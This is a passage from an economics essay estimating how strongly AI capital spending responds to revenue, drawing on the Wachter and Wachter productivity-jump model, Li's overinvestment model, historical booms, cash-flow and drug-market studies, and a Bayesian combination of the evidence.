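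To apply this, they assume that the five companies' $155 billion of spending in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. With a quarter of the stock wearing out each year, the stock was $620 billion. Their figures and forecasts for 2024 to 2027 add up to $2,452 billion. If productivity jumped once by a factor g, that sum had to replace a year's wear on the old stock, enlarge the stock to 620g, and replace three years' wear on the larger stock:

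155 + 620(g − 1) + 465g = 2,452.

The answer is g ≈ 2.7. More than half of the money goes on replacement.

This result depends heavily on how much of the 2022 spending was for AI. Wachter and Wachter count all of it as AI spending and note that a smaller starting stock would imply a larger boom. If only half was for AI and the other half continued unchanged, g would be about 4.4.

Because the AI sector starts at about 3 percent of output, a 2.7-fold jump adds only about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. To allow for further progress, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030:

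| Further jumps | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The paper assumes the 50 percent chance of a jump rather than estimating it. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter explains that "the best way to model nobody knows is a coin flip". The investment data determine the size of each jump, and most of the spread between 5 and 58 percent comes from the coin flips. For the years after 2030, the paper uses the dividend yield of American shares to infer a 4 percent yearly chance of a jump, which makes the AI sector grow about 7 percent a year on average.

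### The response is an assumption

The condition for optimal capital can be rewritten as K = αY/(r + δ), so capital is a constant multiple of the output a company expects. Once capital has adjusted, a 1 percent rise in expected output raises both the capital stock and the yearly spending needed to maintain it by 1 percent, so the spending response is ε = 1.

The output growth that companies must expect, given the same spending, depends on the assumed value of ε. If the capital stock grows 2.7-fold, they must expect output to grow about sevenfold if ε is 0.5, but only 1.9-fold if ε is 1.5. The investment figures fit all three cases, so they can't also test how strongly investment responds. When a listener on the Capitol Forum call asked whether the paper assumes that investments are rational, Wachter agreed that this was "our a priori assumption". GATE has the same limitation, because its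 planner also invests optimally by assumption.

Even with ε = 1 in the long run, yearly spending responds much more strongly at first. In the simplest version of the model, companies close the whole gap in one year, so spending rises from $155 billion to about $1.2 trillion and then settles at about $420 billion. The elasticity of spending with respect to the jump in productivity is about 2 in the first year and 1 afterwards.

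Companies may also be wrong about AI. Suppose they build for a 2.7-fold jump in productivity and it rises only 1.5-fold. The last dollar of capital then brings in 27 cents a year instead of 40, which leaves a return of 2 percent after depreciation. Share prices would fall and some borrowers might default. But the companies would still have responded to their expectations as the model assumes, so their losses would be evidence about their forecasts, not about ε.

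Racing causes a different problem. Companies in a winner-take-all research race can together invest more than is worthwhile, according to a 1980 result by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that Wachter and Wachter cite. Suppose five companies each correctly expect AI to bring in $1 trillion a year, and each expects to get 40 percent of it. Together they build enough capacity for $2 trillion a year. Anyone who inferred the expected market size from their total spending would get twice the size that each company expected.

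To see how much this could matter, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company alone, as if it expected to be the only survivor. Amazon is then investing as if its own AI business will become 2.0 times as productive. The figure is 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle.

Racing need not change ε. When companies expect market shares that add up to more than the whole market, total spending is higher but not necessarily more responsive. It does become more responsive if good news also raises the share each company expects to win. If the expected market doubles to $2 trillion and each company's expected share rises from 40 to 50 percent, planned capacity rises from $2 trillion to $5 trillion, an elasticity of 1.3.

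Other departures from the model would bias the inferred belief in either direction. A company may build less than its forecasts justify because it hopes to keep prices high or because its managers are cautious. It may build more if it expects the government to rescue it. Wachter confirmed on the call that the model leaves out bailouts. She also said that by 2030 the companies' earnings would have to rise by roughly as much as their productivity. Outsiders can therefore use earnings to check the belief later, but not to check how strongly investment responds.

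### Investing to find out how large the technology is

A single jump in productivity also fails to explain the timing of the boom. Wachter and Wachter point out that, with the usual costs of adjusting quickly, investment should slow after a single shock, but AI investment has accelerated. Li (2026) offers an explanation in *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?*, a Federal Reserve staff note that summarises a model Li first built to explain the information technology boom of the 1990s.

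In the model, a breakthrough can raise productivity by an unknown factor A, but only as companies install new capital. Output rises in proportion to the capital stock until the stock reaches the amount that A can support. Investors learn about A by building. If output keeps pace with the stock, they know that A is larger than the gain already realised. If output falls short, they can calculate A exactly, and may find that they have built too much.

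Whether investment speeds up along the way depends on what investors believed at the start. Li's sufficient condition uses the hazard rate H(A), which is the chance that the technology's limit lies just above A, given that it isn't lower. Investment accelerates if

H(γA) / H(A) < 1/γ for every A and every γ above 1.

Put more simply, each further 1 percent gain in productivity must be less likely to reach the limit than the one before. This happens when investors give some weight to enormous gains. With the distribution that Li offers as an example, investors who have seen productivity double give it a 41 percent chance of at least doubling again. After it has quadrupled the chance is 44 percent, and after an eightfold gain it is 47 percent. (The condition fails for this distribution at gains below about 2.5-fold, so investment need not accelerate at the very beginning.)

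Investors in the model are fully rational and allow for the risk of building too much, yet the boom can still end in overinvestment, so excess capital after a boom does not prove that investors were irrational. In an earlier simulation by Li, a large enough breakthrough produces nine years of rising investment before the economy overshoots. Li concludes that AI could produce another long boom that might end in overinvestment, but does not think this necessarily justifies curbing investment in advance.

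The note doesn't estimate ε, and its model suggests that one value may not be enough. During the boom, output that keeps pace with past investment can prompt more investment, but the first shortfall can then stop expansion. The AI data so far cover only a period when revenue was keeping pace, so a response estimated from them would be a poor guide to what happens after a shortfall.

### Railways, telecoms and the size of the AI boom

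Li's main case is the 1990s. American investment in equipment and intellectual property (including software and research) peaked at 11.5 percent of GDP in 2000. By the first quarter of 2026 the share was only slightly below that peak, after rising about 0.8 percentage points since 2024. Li finds that this investment has recently accelerated, relative to GDP, about as fast as in the 1990s, but from a much higher starting level. The 1990s boom left behind "dark fiber", optical cable that nobody was using. Li also mentions the canals and railways of the nineteenth century, both of which ended up with far too much capacity.

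AI investment looks larger in a narrower comparison with telecommunications. Wachter and Wachter put telecommunications investment at about 1.5 percent of American GDP at its peak in the late 1990s. The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure equalled 1.2 percent in 2025 and is forecast to reach 2.4 percent in 2026, though these figures divide worldwide spending by American GDP. After subtracting roughly $150 billion a year of non-AI spending, the shares are about 0.8 percent in 2025 and 1.9 percent in 2026, so only the 2026 forecast exceeds the telecoms peak.

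Wachter and Wachter consider American railways the closest historical parallel. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and peaked at 254,000 in 1916. By 2020 only about 93,000 miles were left, but most of the decline came decades after the boom, when cars and motorways took the traffic. Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the unused cables of the 1990s eventually became useful too.

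These comparisons measure how much people built but not how strongly investment responded to revenue. An 18-fold increase in track over 40 years would imply a high ε if railway revenue had barely grown and a low ε if it had grown a hundredfold. Historians have more years of data than AI forecasters do, but they have the same trouble separating the effect of revenue from other influences on spending.

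Even a good estimate from railways would need adjusting, because AI chips don't last nearly as long as railway equipment. Suppose a change in beliefs leads companies to want 10 percent more capital, and they install it within a year. If a quarter of the stock wears out each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume for AI, yearly investment rises by 40 percent. If only 7 percent wears out, which is their rate for the rest of the economy, it rises by about 140 percent, because normal replacement spending is smaller. The same change in beliefs therefore causes a percentage increase in investment more than three times as large in the industry with durable equipment.

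Durability also affects how quickly investment recovers after a bust. If companies have twice the capital they need and stop buying, depreciation removes the excess in about two and a half years at the AI rate and nearly ten years at the other rate. AI investment could therefore recover sooner than railway building did, although data-centre buildings last much longer than chips.

Selection is also a problem, because people remember the railway and fibre booms for the very reason that investment rose so much. A sample of famous booms will tend to overstate how strongly investment usually responds to a promising technology. I would use these booms mainly as a reason to keep considering high values of ε, not to choose a central estimate.

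### Cash flow and managers' expectations

Economists have most often measured investment responses using data on individual companies, which provide hundreds of observations. In *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988) related investment in plant and equipment to cash flow in the same year for 422 American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984. To separate the effect of cash flow from that of good prospects, they controlled for Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its capital. They also controlled for lasting differences between companies and for differences between years.

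An extra dollar of cash flow was associated with 46 cents of extra investment at the 49 companies that paid the lowest dividends, 36 cents at the 39 companies in the middle, and 23 cents at the other 334. Multiplying each figure by the group's average ratio of cash flow to investment gives elasticities of about 0.53, 0.52 and 0.40. These fall to about 0.33, 0.26 and 0.15 when the regression also includes sales, because some of the apparent effect of cash flow was an effect of higher sales.

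The response grows over time. For the 334 high-dividend companies, Fazzari and colleagues also estimated the effects of the previous two years' cash flow. Adding the three years' effects gives an elasticity of about 0.63, compared with 0.40 from the single-year regression.

Fazzari and colleagues concluded that low-dividend companies invested more out of cash flow because outside money was expensive for them. Kaplan and Zingales (1997), in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, tested this by reading the annual reports of the same 49 companies. They found that in 85 percent of the company-years, the company could have invested more. Investment responded most strongly to cash flow at the 19 companies that were never short of finance, by 70 cents per dollar. The response was 34 cents at the 22 companies that were probably short at some point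 and 18 cents at the eight doubtful cases. At Hewlett-Packard, which had plenty of cash, an extra dollar of cash flow went with $1.15 of investment.

Fazzari and colleagues defended their method in *Investment-cash flow sensitivities are useful* and called the classification of the 49 companies flawed. Kaplan and Zingales rejected these criticisms in *Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities are not Valid Measures of Financing Constraints*.

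Which side is right about finance matters less for an AI forecast, because higher revenue can raise spending either by supplying cash or by persuading managers that demand will last, and ε includes both effects. But the estimates are biased if a good product raises cash flow and would have led the company to invest even without the extra cash. Controlling for Tobin's Q is meant to remove this bias, but Q relies on share prices, which are an imperfect measure of a company's opportunities.

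The low-dividend companies resemble today's hyperscalers in that they spent nearly 90 percent of their cash flow on investment. But they were tiny by comparison, with a median capital stock of $95 million in 1984. Cash flow also differs from revenue, and an elasticity with respect to cash flow has no meaning for a lab like OpenAI that is losing money.

*Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) studies expectations directly, using a quarterly Duke University survey that asks finance chiefs of American companies how much they expect earnings and capital spending to change over the next 12 months. Comparing expected earnings with planned spending avoids much of the delay between a decision and the resulting expenditure. The researchers also matched some answers to company accounts, for 1,133 observations between 2005 and 2012. Expected earnings growth predicted both planned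 and actual investment, even after they controlled for Tobin's Q, financing constraints and uncertainty.

The finance chiefs' errors were predictable from past earnings, which suggests that they projected recent results too far forward. This would make investment more responsive to current revenue. Suppose revenue comes in 10 percent above forecast and managers expect it to be 15 percent higher in future, when they should expect it to stay 10 percent higher. If they invest in proportion to expected revenue, their ε with respect to current revenue is about 1.5, not 1. Spending would then fall back when the extra growth failed to appear.

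### New drugs and the size of the market

Drug companies, like AI labs, spend heavily on research before they have anything to sell. As a population ages, the market for some drugs grows and the market for others shrinks. AI lacks an outside event like this, which changes the market without changing the science.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used American demographic trends to estimate how market size affects the number of new drugs. In a working-paper version, a 1 percent larger potential market for a category of drugs led to 4 to 6 percent more new drugs, including generic copies. In a later version, the increase was about 5 percent for non-generic drugs alone.

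In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues report a preferred elasticity of about 0.25, a twentieth of Acemoglu and Linn's. They measured the market for treating a disease by what patients, insurers and governments would be willing to spend during a drug's patent lifetime, and counted only new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient).

The two studies count different things, but an elasticity of 5 is hard to apply to large changes in any case, because it would mean that a market 50 percent larger attracts more than seven times as many drugs. Neither study measures research spending. If each 1 percent increase in spending yields only half a percent more drugs, spending responds twice as strongly as the number of drugs, which gives a spending elasticity of 0.5 on the lower estimate.

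The table lists the estimates. The elasticities for Kaplan and Zingales are calculated as if every group of the 49 companies had the same average ratio of cash flow to investment.

| Study and group | What changed | What responded | Elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fazzari and colleagues, low-dividend companies | Cash flow | Investment, same year | 0.53, or 0.33 with sales included |
| Fazzari and colleagues, high-dividend companies | Cash flow | Investment, same year | 0.40, or 0.15 with sales included |
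| Fazzari and colleagues, high-dividend companies | Cash flow | Investment, over three years | 0.63 |
| Kaplan and Zingales, never short of finance | Cash flow | Investment, same year | 0.8 |
| Kaplan and Zingales, possibly short of finance | Cash flow | Investment, same year | 0.2 |
| Acemoglu and Linn | Potential market | Number of new drugs | 4 to 6 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Potential market | New chemical entities | 0.25 |

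The highest figure is about 40 times the lowest, but most of the investment estimates lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Investment is also more similar to AI spending than a count of drugs is.

### Combining outside evidence with the AI record

Bayes' rule gives a consistent way to combine such evidence with the AI data. A forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution for ε based on everything except the AI record. Combining the prior with the likelihood, which measures how well each value of ε fits that record, gives an updated distribution called the posterior.

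Suppose the forecaster chooses a normal prior with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which puts 95 percent of the probability between about 0 and 1.2. The three-year cash-flow estimate is close to 0.6, the same-year estimates are mostly lower, and the theory of optimal investment suggests 1 in the long run. Estimates from the drug studies vary too much to move the mean, but they are a reason to keep the distribution wide. The forecaster should leave the 2.7-fold productivity jump out of the prior because it comes from the same AI spending that the forecaster is about to use as data.

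The likelihood uses the pooled growth ratio of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which will be about 0.8. Their combined revenue is growing about fivefold, or 1.61 in natural logarithms. If spending would have grown or shrunk by a factor of 2.7 (1 in natural logarithms) even with flat revenue, the ratio would be off by 1/1.61, or about 0.6. Two-way causation and errors in the figures add uncertainty, so a standard deviation of 0.8 is reasonable.

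With normal distributions, the posterior mean is an average in which each source counts in proportion to one divided by its variance:

(0.6/0.3² + 0.8/0.8²) / (1/0.3² + 1/0.8²) ≈ 0.62.

The posterior standard deviation is 0.28. The AI record gets about 12 percent of the weight, moves the mean by 0.02 and hardly narrows the range. Forecasters who start elsewhere also end up close to where they began:

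| Starting view | Prior mean and standard deviation | Posterior mean and standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed outside evidence | 0.60 ± 0.30 | 0.62 ± 0.28 |
| Optimal investment in the long run | 1.00 ± 0.30 | 0.98 ± 0.28 |
| The lower cash-flow estimates | 0.30 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.15 |
| Little trust in any outside evidence | 0.60 ± 1.00 | 0.72 ± 0.62 |

The last forecaster learns the most from the AI data but ends up with a range so wide that it includes negative values.

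Even the first posterior leaves the size of the loop's effect very uncertain. If the return effect φ is 0.8, the loop multiplies an outside change in spending by 2.0 at the posterior mean, and by about 1.1 and about 17 at the ends of the 95 percent range. There is also roughly a 1 percent chance that ε exceeds 1.25, in which case the loop no longer settles.

A little better evidence would change this considerably. Suppose a survey of companies' spending plans at different revenue levels gave an ε of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.15. The first forecaster's estimate would move to 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the range for the multiplier would shrink to between 1.2 and 2.3.
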